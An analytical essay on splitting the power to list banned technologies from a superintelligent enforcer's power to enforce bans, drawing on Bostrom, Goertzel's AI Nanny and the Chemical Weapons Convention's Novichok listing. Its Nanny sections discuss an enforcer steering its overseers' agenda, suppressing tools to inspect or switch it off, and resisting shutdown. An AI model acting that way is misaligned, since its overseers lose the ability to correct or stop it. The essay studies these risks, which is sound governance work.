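# Separating the power to list dangerous technologies from the power to enforce bans

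## The proposal that people list and a superintelligence enforces

Some writers on catastrophic risk have considered giving a very capable AI system the job of stopping dangerous technologies everywhere on Earth. In the simplest version, the system also decides what counts as dangerous. A more cautious arrangement would split the job. People, or an international body acting for them, would hold *listing power*, the authority to decide which technologies to ban. The system would hold only *enforcement power*, the authority and means to detect and stop whatever is on the list. Keeping the two powers apart is difficult when the enforcer knows far more than the people who write the list.

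Most of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *How Long Before Superintelligence?* defines a *superintelligence* as an intellect that far outdoes the most gifted people at almost everything, from creative work in science to social skills and general wisdom. Social skills matter here because an enforcer with a better grasp of chemistry than any chemist would also be more persuasive than any diplomat, and diplomats are the likely members of an international body that writes the list.

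*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and territory. The concept is broader than world government. A singleton could be a democratic world republic, a world dictatorship, or a friendly superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart. Any of these could solve global coordination problems, such as arms races that every state would rather avoid.

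Two of Bostrom's remarks in the same note together outline the divided arrangement. One is that a superintelligent singleton need not manage daily life and could be a "subtle enforcer of certain background conditions", almost undetectable to the people living under it. The other is that the inhabitants of a singleton, or their elected representatives, could decide its goals and actions. Bostrom does not explain how the inhabitants would keep that power, and his definition shows why they might struggle to. If the machine can defeat every threat to its supremacy by itself, then it is the agency at the top and could ignore the representatives' right to decide.

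### Why some authors want a global enforcer

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom argues at length for enforcement on this scale. He pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons turned out grey because fissile material is hard to make. If a battery, a piece of metal and some glass had been enough to set off a nuclear explosion, keeping the method secret would have failed because physics students would have rediscovered it. Glass and metal are too common to remove, and a few people would have acted whatever the penalty. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million could not be deterred, which comes to over eight thousand people in a world of eight billion.

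His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. By devastation he means an event at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. In the semi-anarchic default condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals, nothing can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary so widely that somebody will always want destruction. He sees little prospect of changing people's motives, so the two general remedies left are policing good enough to intercept anyone who begins preparing an act of mass destruction, and global governance strong enough to bind states.

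Bostrom does not give these powers to a superintelligence. In his illustration, the "High-tech Panopticon", everybody wears a device with cameras and microphones, algorithms flag suspicious movements, and human officers decide how to respond. He calculates that such a system would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He declines to judge whether the protection would be worth the risk of tyranny.

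A machine enforcer is a more natural idea when the dangerous technology is AI itself, because making one AI system safe does nothing about the system in the next laboratory. *Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) therefore separates local solutions, which fix a single system, from global ones, which cover every system on Earth. One family of global solutions uses the first superintelligent AI to prevent the creation of any others. The enforcers discussed in the paper differ greatly in ability. The Simplest is a distributed surveillance network that has little intelligence of its own and enforces a universal ban on self-improving systems. Ben Goertzel's AI Nanny is far more capable and would judge the danger itself. A simple network suits anyone who wants people to control the list, because it lacks the intelligence to dispute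 their choices, but it would also be easier to fool. The case for a superintelligent enforcer rests on the worry that the people or machines evading the ban will be clever.

Many people who want dangerous technologies banned would ban the superintelligent enforcer first. Article I of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, forbids parties to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence "by any means". *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a commentary by a former UK Defence Secretary for the British defence think tank RUSI, also calls for a prohibition. Turchin and colleagues object that a country that set out to build an AI with orders to suppress all other AIs would give its rivals a motive for a pre-emptive strike. These are objections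 to having the enforcer at all. Who writes its list matters only if somebody builds one anyway and it mostly follows its instructions, which are both large assumptions.

### Five steps from discovery to prevention

In an invented example, a university laboratory publishes a technique called fast folding, which lets a small team make a protein of almost any shape in an afternoon, on equipment that most hospitals own. Doctors want it for vaccines, but a few of the proteins it can make are poisons with no antidote. Controlling fast folding takes five steps: proposing an entry on the list, deciding whether to adopt it, interpreting it in doubtful cases, detecting breaches, and stopping them.

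Before any vote, someone has to notice the danger and propose a change to the listing body, the people or institution with the formal right to change the list. A biologist or a government might do this. But an enforcer that reads every laboratory's output would probably notice first, and it may be the only party able to show that the poisons work. If most proposals come from the enforcer, it has a large say in what the listing body discusses and what that body never hears about.

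The body could ban fast protein folding outright, ban it only for proteins above a certain size, license it to hospitals, or leave it alone. The arrangement clearly gives this decision to people.

Someone has to interpret the entries on the list. A year after fast folding is banned, a company in another country might start selling a kit that takes two days instead of an afternoon and skips one of the published stages. The wording of the entry may not settle whether this counts as fast folding. If the enforcer decides, and answers thousands of such questions a day, its answers determine what the ban covers. If every doubtful case goes back to the body, the company will have shipped the kit before the delegates meet.

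To detect a former student using the technique in a garage, the machine has to watch many permitted uses as well, because fast folding runs on ordinary hospital equipment. Giving the machine the job of enforcement doesn't settle how much it may watch or whether it needs anybody's permission. For surveillance systems in general, Bostrom suggests a design in which several independent stakeholders must all consent before the system can operate. Applied here, that would give people a role in detection, which looked fully automatic.

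To stop banned work, the enforcer disables the equipment in the garage, or locks the door and calls the police. On any reading of the proposal, this is the superintelligence's job.

"People list, the machine enforces" clearly assigns only two of the five powers, deciding to the people and stopping to the machine. Nobody is assigned to propose or interpret bans, and detection has an operator but nobody to set its limits. An enforcer could follow the formula exactly and still choose what the body considers, how far each ban extends and whom to watch.

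### The case for keeping the list in human hands

Knowing everything about fast folding would not settle whether to ban it. Somebody still has to weigh quicker vaccines against a small chance of mass poisoning and decide who should bear the loss, and an enforcer has no special claim to make those judgments just because it knows more physics. Bostrom makes a similar judgment when he argues against research into laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium. He thinks slightly cheaper nuclear energy could hardly make up for easier access to bomb material. He is probably right, but his argument depends on how much cheap power is worth, and a country short of electricity might value it more than he does.

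A defender of the all-powerful enforcer can reply that the definition of superintelligence includes general wisdom, so the machine might be better at the weighing as well. The answer has to be that people who must live under a ban have a claim to make the decision, even if they make it somewhat worse. This is persuasive for a technique whose worst outcome is a local disaster, but it gets weaker as the stakes rise. With a true black ball, one wrong refusal to list could end the civilisation that holds the right to decide, and many people would give up some of that right for a better decision.

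A list also limits what the enforcer may do. Bostrom's vulnerable-world argument supports a much narrower power than general law enforcement, namely the capacity to suppress activities that a very large supermajority of the population strongly disapproves of. An enforcer with that limit needs some way to find out what the supermajority rejects, and a list that people adopt by vote is an obvious candidate. With a list, outsiders can compare what the enforcer did with what it was permitted to do, and laboratories can know that a technique not on the list is allowed. However, a fixed list contains only the dangers somebody has already thought of, and in Bostrom's urn metaphor nobody knows whether a technology is dangerous until it has been invented.

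The remaining argument is that a listing body can correct mistakes. If a cheap antidote to the fast-folding poisons appears five years after the ban, the body can remove them from the list. An enforcer with a fixed goal and no listing body provides no way to lift a ban. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) summarises one such enforcer, the "Gatekeeper" from the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0*, a superintelligence that interferes only as much as it must to prevent another superintelligence. Although it bans only that one technology, in that scenario "technological progress is forever stymied".

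The power to reverse a ban matters especially under a singleton, which has no neighbours to correct its mistakes. Bostrom observes that when one state among several adopts a ruinous policy, other states may overtake it or intervene, some of its people may emigrate, and better ideas may filter in from abroad. Giving the listing body the right to delete entries is an attempt to restore one means of correction, but it works only as long as the enforcer obeys the deletions. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) expect autonomous systems to take over more and more decisions, even if they start as subservient tools, and to become ever harder to replace, whether or not they stay subservient. If that happens, the right to delete entries could stop having any effect even though nobody had repealed it.

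### Rubber stamps and late bans

The division could fail if the listing body approved whatever the enforcer asked for. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the recognised right to decide, from *real authority*, effective control over the decision. In their economic model, a poorly informed superior approves a subordinate's proposal for fear of picking something worse. Delegates could do the same if they received a request to ban fast folding, backed by a proof that none of them could follow. Their vote would then be a *rubber stamp*, an approval they would have given whatever the merits of the request.

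This can happen without anyone being dishonest. If the enforcer is right nearly every time, it is sensible to approve its requests. But a long run of approvals doesn't show whether the listing body can still refuse bad advice.

The opposite failure is that the body acts too slowly, or too politically, to list real dangers. Even when nobody disputes that the stakes are large, it takes time to explain the need for an international agreement, answer objections, negotiate terms and build the machinery. Hold-outs can delay the result for decades, as Bostrom points out, and by the time one country has been persuaded another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear annihilation was a real threat, but several decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. With a black ball, Bostrom writes, the lead time could in an unfavourable case be as short as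 hours or days. States may also vote according to their commercial interests. A state whose companies sell folding kits has a reason to vote against listing them, and its commercial rival has a reason to vote for it, regardless of the poison risk.

Secrecy makes both problems worse. In Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, the physicist Leo Szilard sees the danger first but cannot persuade his colleagues without spreading the dangerous knowledge. An enforcer that asks a body of many states to list a simple and deadly technique would face the same dilemma. It could share its full evidence, which would show every delegation how to make the weapon, or it could ask them to vote on trust, which leads to rubber-stamping.

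Remedies for slowness tend to encourage rubber-stamping, and remedies for rubber-stamping tend to cause delay. If the enforcer may add temporary entries in an emergency, bans arrive in time, but the body then meets to consider measures already in force. If the body requires a large majority and months of independent review, its approval means more, but fast folding spreads in the meantime. For surveillance, Bostrom proposes building the capacity in advance and keeping it mostly unused until a need appears. This avoids a delay of years for construction, but somebody must still decide when to switch the system on, and he concedes that having it on standby could itself make oppression more likely.

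Nobody has run this arrangement with a superhuman enforcer, so evidence on both dangers has to come from existing institutions. Four are useful because each divides the five steps differently and has a long record of decisions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, states control the lists of chemicals and an international inspectorate checks compliance. Under the United Nations drug treaties, the World Health Organization gives expert advice and a political commission votes. In the United States, the agency that enforces the drug laws also helps write the schedules. Judges who approve searches decide what the police may look at, a step that the formula only partly settles.

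The enforcers in all four are human and know only somewhat more than the people they answer to. If a listing body lost control to such an enforcer, it would very likely lose control to a superintelligence too. A body that kept control is much weaker evidence that people could control a superintelligence. Goertzel's proposal and the draft treaty on superintelligence are designed for a much larger gap in knowledge, but they exist only on paper. Experiments in which people judge the advice of a more capable AI come closest to measuring that gap, though with far less at stake than a ban on a technology.

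## Goertzel's AI Nanny, an enforcer that judges the danger itself

The AI Nanny is a global enforcer with no separate body that lists dangerous technologies. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2011) states its goals individually in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, so it is fairly easy to see where the power to judge danger lies and what would change if another body held it.

Goertzel expects a Singularity, a point at which AI far beyond human ability remakes the world, and he thinks nobody yet knows how to make it go well. People can also do more and more damage with less money, education and intelligence. The futurist Ray Kurzweil proposes "fine-grained relinquishment", in effect a list of dangerous technologies to give up while keeping the rest. Goertzel doubts this would work without an AI Nanny to "guide and enforce" it, because government regulators are slow and unsophisticated and technology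 keeps accelerating. He wants the AI Nanny to help choose the bans as well as police them, and anyone who would leave the choice to people has to answer his objection about speed.

Goertzel calls the nanny mildly superhuman, although he puts its lead over humans at roughly that of humans over apes. It would be connected to worldwide surveillance and would control a massive force of robots, with links to robot factories, buildings and self-driving cars. It would have an explicit set of goals and choose whatever actions it calculated would best achieve them. These goals would include helping to abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of food, water and housing, along with strong inhibitions against changing its goals or rapidly raising its own intelligence. It would have to hand over control of the world within 200 years, a figure he admits is somewhat arbitrary.

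Goertzel chose the name because a nanny leaves when the children have grown up. But one of the machine's goals is to hand control to a more intelligent AI. People would have two centuries to work out what sort of successor they want, though none of the goals gives them the right to choose it. His later paper, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), also allows for a nanny that holds off the Singularity and keeps people under its judgment for ever.

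### Who decides what is dangerous

The nanny must prevent "technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals", which leaves much to its judgment. Fast folding, the hypothetical technique for making proteins on hospital equipment, would allow both quicker vaccines, which would help to abolish disease, and cheap poisons, which would hinder the goal of abolishing involuntary death. The nanny would weigh these effects against each other, and its decision would bind every hospital on Earth. It would perform all five steps, from proposing a ban to stopping the banned work.

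The nanny would judge a technology by whether it endangers the nanny's goals, which usually but not always means that it endangers people. The nanny would have to suppress a cheap device that jams cameras, even though the device hurts nobody. It would also have to suppress a tool that let outsiders rewrite its goals, because it would then stop pursuing its current ones. In a reply to one critic, Goertzel adds that these goals would include staying smarter and more powerful than any human for the whole 200 years. Suppressing technologies that endanger its goals would therefore protect the nanny's own position as well as the public.

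The case for letting the best-informed party judge a danger is serious, but that party could also share its knowledge as an adviser. Bostrom recounts the American nuclear test Castle Bravo in 1954. The scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons, give or take 2, because they assumed that only one of the two lithium isotopes in the bomb would contribute to the reaction. Both contributed, the yield was 15 megatons, and fallout poisoned islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Few people alive knew more about the subject than these scientists, and a vote among diplomats would not have found their error. A cleverer machine might have found it and given them a better calculation, without also deciding whether the test went ahead.

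### Two checks the nanny applies to itself

Two of the goals look like protection against bad judgment. One is a strong inhibition against actions whose result "a strong majority of humans would oppose" if they knew about them in advance. The nanny predicts what people would think, without holding a vote, and decides what counts as a strong majority and how much people would need to know. People who knew only that fast folding was about to disappear might object, but they might agree after a very persuasive machine told them about the poisons. Other goals can also override an inhibition if they weigh heavily enough. A summary on GreaterWrong, a mirror of the discussion forum LessWrong, states the goal even more loosely, as a reluctance to act against humanity's "extrapolated desires".

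The other check is an instruction to the nanny to be open-minded when intelligent, thoughtful people suggest that it is misreading its goals. The nanny decides who is thoughtful and whether their suggestions have merit. The instruction doesn't cover people who argue that the nanny has understood a goal correctly but the goal itself is bad.

A critic asked Goertzel how anyone could state the nanny's goals precisely enough, and what would happen if it came to interpret them in a way nobody intended. He grants that this is a tough problem without a perfect solution. The nanny might misinterpret the instruction to be open-minded and then refuse to reconsider its mistakes about everything else. He argues that people should get a feel for the system before giving it too much power, and that the project only has to be better than the alternatives. That may be fair as a comparison of risks, but it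 leaves the nanny as the only judge of whether it has gone wrong.

### The same nanny with a list

Suppose the prevention goal were to prevent whatever is on a list kept by an assembly of states, and everything else stayed the same.

The rewritten goal would let people correct some mistakes after the nanny starts. When one critic asks what happens if somebody notices a fatal flaw just after the start and nobody can undo it, Goertzel replies only "Oops." Another critic supposes that people learn how to build a safe successor after 20 years but have to wait another 180, and Goertzel recommends patience. Under the rewritten goal, the body could delete an entry from the list in year 20 without altering the machine or its instruction to follow the list. People still couldn't correct a flaw in the machine's other goals.

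Goertzel's nanny could stop a new danger, such as fast folding, on the afternoon it appeared. The rewritten nanny has no instruction to act until the body votes, and nothing requires it to tell the body what it has seen. However, it is still ordered to abolish involuntary death. If it saw somebody preparing to poison a city with an unlisted technique, that order would give it a reason to intervene, and it would again be judging danger for itself. Limiting its goal to preventing what is on the list would stop this, but the nanny would then let the poisoner carry on. The body could instead list mass killing by any means, but then the nanny would have to judge which laboratory work counted as preparation. An emergency listing, a temporary addition made before the ordinary procedure is complete, would shorten the wait but not remove it.

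*Borderline cases.* Under the original goal, a company gains nothing by leaving one stage out of a two-day folding kit, because the nanny judges the kit only by what it can do. A list gives people a reason to design around its wording. The body might respond with a class entry describing a family of techniques, such as "any method by which a small team can make a lethal protein". A broader description leaves more for the nanny to decide. It would help to replace the vague duty to be open-minded with a rule that the body's reading of an entry is final. The nanny would then be subject to an outside check for the first time, though only in cases that somebody brought to the body.

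*Threats to the enforcer.* Under the rewritten goal, camera jammers would be legal until the body banned them, which it would probably do at its first meeting. Until then, a poisoner could use one to fold proteins unobserved. The body might well decide not to ban the tools for inspecting the nanny or switching it off, which the original goal forbids. People would badly need those tools if the nanny stopped obeying, so this is perhaps the biggest gain from the rewriting. The gain is not secure, because a switched-off nanny can't prevent anything on the list or cure diseases, and a machine that calculates how best to achieve its goals therefore has a reason to resist being switched off.

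Goertzel also considers the AI researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that AI systems would tend to seek resources and power. He replies that the argument is mainly evolutionary and applies to an AI competing with rough equals, which the nanny would not have. He adds that "power corrupts" is about human psychology. These replies may be right about greed and rivalry, but they don't address a machine that resists being switched off simply because that would stop it from finishing its work.

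The nanny may need some of the technologies that the body bans, such as cameras the size of insects. If the bans apply to the nanny, the delegates could cripple their enforcer by accident. If they don't, the nanny ends up as the only owner of everything people thought too dangerous to exist. The body could grant exemptions one at a time, but it would mostly have to trust the nanny's account of what it needed.

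The handover causes a worse conflict. Many listing bodies would put superintelligence at the top of the list. By year 200 the nanny would then have to give a more intelligent AI control of the world while also preventing any such AI from being built. Under the original wording the two goals are compatible, because the handover is one of the goals the nanny protects. Under the new wording somebody must decide which instruction takes priority. If the list does, people can choose when the successor arrives and whether it arrives at all, a power Goertzel never gave them.

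The list also creates a new way to take control of the enforcer. One critic feared that the developers would build in a secret override so that the nanny obeyed only them. Goertzel answers that they would have reason not to, since rivals who suspected an override would probably capture and torture them for the password. He adds that an open, international and democratic project would reduce the danger. A listing body is an official version of that override, because whoever controls its votes can direct a worldwide police force against encrypted messaging or an opposition party's printing presses. Rivals would therefore have a similar reason to capture and torture the delegates. After a coup or a disputed vote, the nanny would also have to decide which group of people was the real listing body.

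### Would a list make the nanny easier to build safely?

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon object to the whole plan in their chapter *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012). According to GreaterWrong's summary, they argue that building a safe nanny requires solving most, if not all, of the problems of building a friendly AI. A friendly AI, in the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's sense, is a vastly superhuman system whose goals remain good for people however much it improves itself. If they are right, the nanny would gain very little time, because anyone able to build a safe one would almost be able to build the friendly AI it was meant to allow time for.

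In an essay that predates the chapter, Goertzel rejects as wholly implausible the stronger claim that the nanny would be the harder of the two to build. The nanny does not redesign itself, so its builders need not show that its goals would survive redesign. That makes their task easier, but they would still have to state the goals correctly. He also thinks that turning an advanced AI into a nanny would be manageable if the AI had explicit goals, but might be a more serious problem if it imitated the brain and its designers understood it only weakly. Today's most capable systems are large neural networks that acquire their behaviour in training, which puts them closer to his difficult case. They lack the line of code that the rewriting above assumes, where a programmer could swap one goal for another.

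With a list, the builders would not have to teach the machine what makes a technology too dangerous, but they would still have to teach it to enforce a ban sensibly. The surest way to end fast folding is to wreck every hospital laboratory in the world, and a one-line list does not rule that out. Alignment Forum's *FAI-complete* describes a similar argument that even an AI system that serves only as a tool has to make complicated decisions, such as how many resources to use, and could go catastrophically wrong in so many ways that making it safe amounts to solving friendly AI. An enforcer with robots everywhere could go wrong in many more ways. It would also have to be honest with the listing body and obey deletions from the list, so the list probably removes the smaller part of the problem.

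Most of Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection still stands for a superintelligent enforcer, but a less intelligent one might escape more of it. Turchin and colleagues place two designs between a simple surveillance network and Goertzel's nanny. One is an AI, built as a large international project, that relies on an enormous store of data and recorded solutions. The other is a police force of many narrow AI systems. They think Goertzel's version would be just as hard to control as any other strong AI, whereas a weaker one might be able to control research while remaining under human control. A list suits these weaker systems well, because they need somebody to tell them what is dangerous.

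### Who judges in Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom argues that protecting civilisation would, in a range of scenarios, take powers of surveillance and intervention comparable to the nanny's. He does not settle whether the world should create those powers, and he names no body to decide which technologies are too dangerous. His preventive policing is aimed at actions that are "highly illegal", which leaves that judgment to whoever makes the law. He also limits it to activities that a very large supermajority condemns, whereas Goertzel's nanny can act unless a strong majority objects. If 45 per cent of people wanted fast folding banned and 55 per cent opposed a ban, Bostrom's argument would not support policing it, but Goertzel's nanny could probably still impose the ban, because 55 per cent is hardly a strong majority.

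People also settle the doubtful cases in the High-tech Panopticon. In a note, Bostrom suggests that ordinary citizens could do some of the officers' work. The system would send an anonymised video to 100 people chosen at random, and the authorities would receive the identifiable version if at least ten of them thought it deserved investigation.

He is vaguer about the world level, where he says global institutions should be able to regulate the deployment of potential black-ball technologies but doesn't explain how they would identify one. He writes that the hypothesis would in theory require only a single superpower dominant enough to impose a scheme on everyone else in a dire emergency, though the superpower would presumably decide which emergencies were dire.

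Until such institutions exist, Bostrom wants researchers, funders and regulators to hold back dangerous lines of work and speed up protective ones, which leaves the judgment to thousands of people. He acknowledges that if enough people can each decide alone to publish a weapon design, one of them probably will, however unwise it is. A common list would replace those separate decisions with a single one, if somebody could enforce it.

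One of his notes describes a law that comes close to such a list. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 classifies all information about the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons, whoever produces it, unless the government declassifies it. The law covers discoveries not yet made, and new designs stay secret even if officials are slow to act or do nothing. Congress could write it because everybody already knew what a nuclear bomb could do.

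## The Chemical Weapons Convention and the Novichok amendment

The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers weapons that nobody has invented yet. The treaty came into force in 1997, and its 193 member states have promised not to develop, make, stockpile or use chemical weapons. International inspectors employed by its agency in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), work from three lists of chemicals that only the member states can change. This is probably the closest existing arrangement to the formula in which people list technologies and a machine enforces the bans, except that here civil servants do the enforcing.

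The convention's member states left its lists of chemicals unchanged for 23 years. They first amended the lists after someone tried to kill a former spy in Salisbury, England, with an unlisted Novichok nerve agent.

### Who does what

Article VIII of the Chemical Weapons Convention gives final authority to the Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has one vote. The Conference normally meets once a year and tries to settle matters of substance by consensus. If the members cannot agree, the chair postpones the vote for 24 hours while looking for a compromise, then two-thirds of those present and voting can decide. Members have traditionally tried hard to avoid such votes, but no state has a veto.

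An Executive Council of 41 states supervises the organisation between sessions of the Conference, which elects the members by region for two-year terms. Normally, 16 of the seats go to the countries with the most important chemical industries in their regions. Those countries have the most to lose from a careless listing, and they employ many chemists. Decisions of substance need the votes of two-thirds of all members, or 28 states.

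The Technical Secretariat comes closest to an enforcer. It consists of inspectors, other staff and a Director-General, whom the Conference appoints for four years and can reappoint once. None of them may take instructions from a government. Inspectors must use the least intrusive effective methods and request only the information they need. The Council approves the inspection agreements that the Secretariat negotiates with states. The treaty therefore limits how closely the enforcer may watch, in addition to separating enforcement from listing.

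The Director-General also appoints a Scientific Advisory Board of independent experts, after consulting the states. The Board advises him so that he can advise the Council and the Conference. OPCW (2019) records that the Board met in June 2019 and that he gave the Council his response to its report in September. Scientific advice therefore reaches the states largely through the head of the inspectorate. If a superintelligent enforcer held his post, it would choose the experts and comment on their findings for the listing body. This arrangement is tolerable under the convention because the larger states have their own chemists.

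The convention leaves punishment mostly to governments. The Council can ask a state to correct a breach by a deadline, and it can inform the other members and take a grave and urgent case to the United Nations Security Council. The Conference can take measures to remedy a breach, but it cannot expel the offending state, and the OPCW cannot arrest suspects or freeze bank accounts. After the Salisbury attack, Britain and its allies expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats. Sanders-Zakre (2019) reports in *OPCW Moves to Update Banned Chemicals List* that the European Union froze the assets of the two alleged attackers and the head of their intelligence agency and barred them from travelling to the EU.

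### A ban on purposes and a list for inspectors

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons through a general definition. Its lists of chemicals, called schedules, are often mistaken for the ban. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) quotes the definition, under which chemical weapons include all "toxic chemicals and their precursors, except where intended for purposes not prohibited". Precursors are the ingredients used to make a poison. This rule, known as the general purpose criterion, covers any poison, known or undiscovered, that someone intends to use to harm people or animals.

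The schedules determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors routinely check. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few or no uses except as weapons or ingredients for weapons. Schedules 2 and 3 cover chemicals that could serve as weapons but also have considerable peaceful uses. Those in Schedule 3 are used by industry on a large scale. A state that wants to keep a Schedule 1 chemical, say to test gas masks, must describe the facility to the OPCW, admit inspectors and announce its plans every year. Laboratories that make only very small amounts for research or medicine are exempt.

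The Salisbury attack was therefore illegal even though the nerve agent was not on any schedule. But nobody had to declare stocks of it, and inspectors had no routine reason to look for it.

A ban based on purpose is much harder to enforce than one based on a list. Chlorine disinfects drinking water and appears on none of the schedules, yet OPCW investigators reported its use as a weapon in the Syrian town of Douma, as the conference observer Richard Guthrie notes in CBW Events' *The 24th Conference of States Parties* (2019). A chemist can establish that a cylinder holds chlorine, but to judge what its owner means to do with it, somebody has to find out who had the cylinder, where they took it and why. With a Schedule 1 chemical, the inspector mostly compares a sample with the schedule and the amount held with the amount declared, which still leaves some doubtful cases, but far fewer.

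The criterion closes the gap left by giving Goertzel's nanny a list, because the convention makes it illegal to poison people with a technique even before that technique is listed. Applied to fast folding, a ban by purpose would forbid making proteins to poison people but still allow making vaccines. The states could then list the equipment that hospitals must declare.

However, the enforcer would have to judge the intentions of everybody who owned the equipment. OPCW inspectors seldom have to make such judgements on their own, because they report to states that argue about the findings, sometimes for years. A superintelligent enforcer that could act on its own judgement of people's intentions would have most of the power that the list was supposed to keep from it. People who want to withhold that power could let the machine act alone on listed items and make it refer suspicions about everything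 else to a human institution, but they would have to accept that the institution might act too late.

Alexander Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, thinks the list has limits as a way of carrying out such a general ban. In *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals*, a 2022 paper for the United Nations disarmament research institute, he suggests that member states reaffirm and clarify the criterion.

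### How a chemical gets onto the list

Article XV of the Chemical Weapons Convention provides two ways to change the treaty. A special conference must approve amendments to the main text by a majority of all members, with no votes against, and every state that voted in favor must then ratify them. Administrative and technical changes to the annexes follow an easier procedure, as do all changes to the schedules. The easier procedure doesn't cover the rules on challenge inspections, which a draft treaty on superintelligence has since borrowed.

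Any member state may propose a change to the schedules. The Director-General passes the proposal on to the other states and has 60 days to work out its consequences. Within 90 days of receiving the proposal, the Council recommends adopting or rejecting it. If no state objects in the next 90 days, the recommendation becomes the decision. A single objection sends the proposal to the next session of the Conference, which can decide by a two-thirds vote if it fails to reach consensus. An approved change normally takes effect 180 days after the Director-General announces it.

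Silence therefore counts as agreement with the Council, whether it recommends adopting or rejecting a change. This gives the Council considerable influence, because most of the 193 members will not study a chemical dossier unless someone alerts them. A lone objector can delay a change but cannot block it.

The Director-General evaluates proposals and may add information, but he cannot make proposals himself. The enforcing side therefore has no formal power to set the agenda, though the Director-General can ask his scientists a question whose answer prompts a state to act.

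If the Council uses all the time it is allowed and nobody objects, the procedure lasts 360 days. The Council or the Conference can shorten the last 180 days, but there is no emergency listing. A proposal to put fast folding on such a list would give people who wanted to use it most of a year's notice.

### The agents that governments kept off the list

Novichok, Russian for "newcomer", refers to several families of nerve agents that Soviet chemists developed during the Cold War. Western governments knew about them by the 1990s. According to Costanzi and Koblentz, these governments did not try to include the agents in the treaty because they feared exposing their intelligence sources and publicising a new class of nerve agents. The list that states signed in 1993 therefore omitted some of the deadliest poisons known to several of the governments that wrote it. Their dilemma was much like Szilard's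 in Bostrom's story of the easy nuclear bomb, since seeking a ban risked drawing attention to the weapon.

A former Soviet chemist later described the Novichok agents in a book. When the Scientific Advisory Board prepared its advice for the 2013 treaty review, some observers wanted the schedules revised. The Board made no specific recommendation to change them and said it had too little information to comment on whether Novichoks existed, according to an OPCW summary. It added that the treaty's definition would cover any new poison. The inspectorate's expert advisers therefore knew less about the subject than some member states did, whereas a superintelligent enforcer would know more than the member states.

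On 4 March 2018 Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had defected to Britain, and his daughter fell ill in Salisbury. Nine days later Britain told the Council that Russia was highly likely to be implicated. Russia has always denied involvement. An OPCW team took its own samples, and independent laboratories found the same chemical that Britain had identified. In June two residents of nearby Amesbury found a discarded perfume bottle containing the chemical, and one of them, Dawn Sturgess, died.

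Members of the Council soon began discussing changes to the list. On 4 April Guatemala asked the Technical Secretariat whether the attack called for the Article XV procedure. Two weeks later Russia recommended that the Director-General draft the change himself. Kelle points out that those making such requests did not fully appreciate that a state had to submit the proposal. Within seven weeks of the attack, a member of the listing body had tried to hand the job of proposing changes to the enforcing side. Nobody had pressured Russia to do this, and the Secretariat had not asked for the power. Russia probably chose the Secretariat because it was the obvious place to send a technical problem, and it would be an even more obvious choice if it were superintelligent.

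The Director-General did what he could within his powers and asked the Board for advice on new types of nerve agent. He sent the request on 30 April 2018, and 12 Board members volunteered to work on it (OPCW, 2019). He also asked the member states to share what they knew. The Board's answer, dated 3 July in OPCW's *Scientific Advisory Board 2018* (2019), has not been published. Kelle reports that the Board recommended considering whether the schedules should change, and that it wanted laboratories to have the data needed to recognise the new agents. It reportedly found no peaceful use for Novichoks, which matters because Schedule 1 is meant for chemicals with few or no such uses.

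### Two proposals and one gavel

Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed adding two families of Novichok agents to Schedule 1 on 16 October 2018. Each was a class entry, which covers a large family of chemicals by description. Costanzi and Koblentz give the date as 25 October, but the text of the Council's decision published by the Government of Canada shows that this is the date on the document. Russia made its own proposal, covering five groups of chemicals, on 30 November.

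| Step | Time allowed | Canada, Netherlands and United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | No limit | 16 October 2018 | 30 November 2018 |
| Director-General's evaluation | 60 days from receipt | 14 December 2018 | 29 January 2019 |
| Council's recommendation | 90 days from receipt | 14 January 2019, in favour | 25 February 2019, against |
| Objection | 90 days from the recommendation | 9 April 2019, by Russia | 9 April 2019, by Burundi |
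| Decision of the Conference | Next session | 27 November 2019, adopted | 27 November 2019, adopted without the fifth group |
| Entry into force | 180 days from the announcement | 7 June 2020 | 7 June 2020 |

The Director-General and the Council used nearly all the time they had. The Council endorsed the joint proposal by consensus, but Russia dissociated itself from the decision, which no Council member had done before. Dissociation lets a state record its disagreement without forcing a vote, as McLeish explains in *Use of novichok agents*, published in the yearbook of SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. Russia's ambassador complained that the Secretariat had ignored more than 300 pages of Russian material on several hundred compounds, and called the joint proposal politically motivated.

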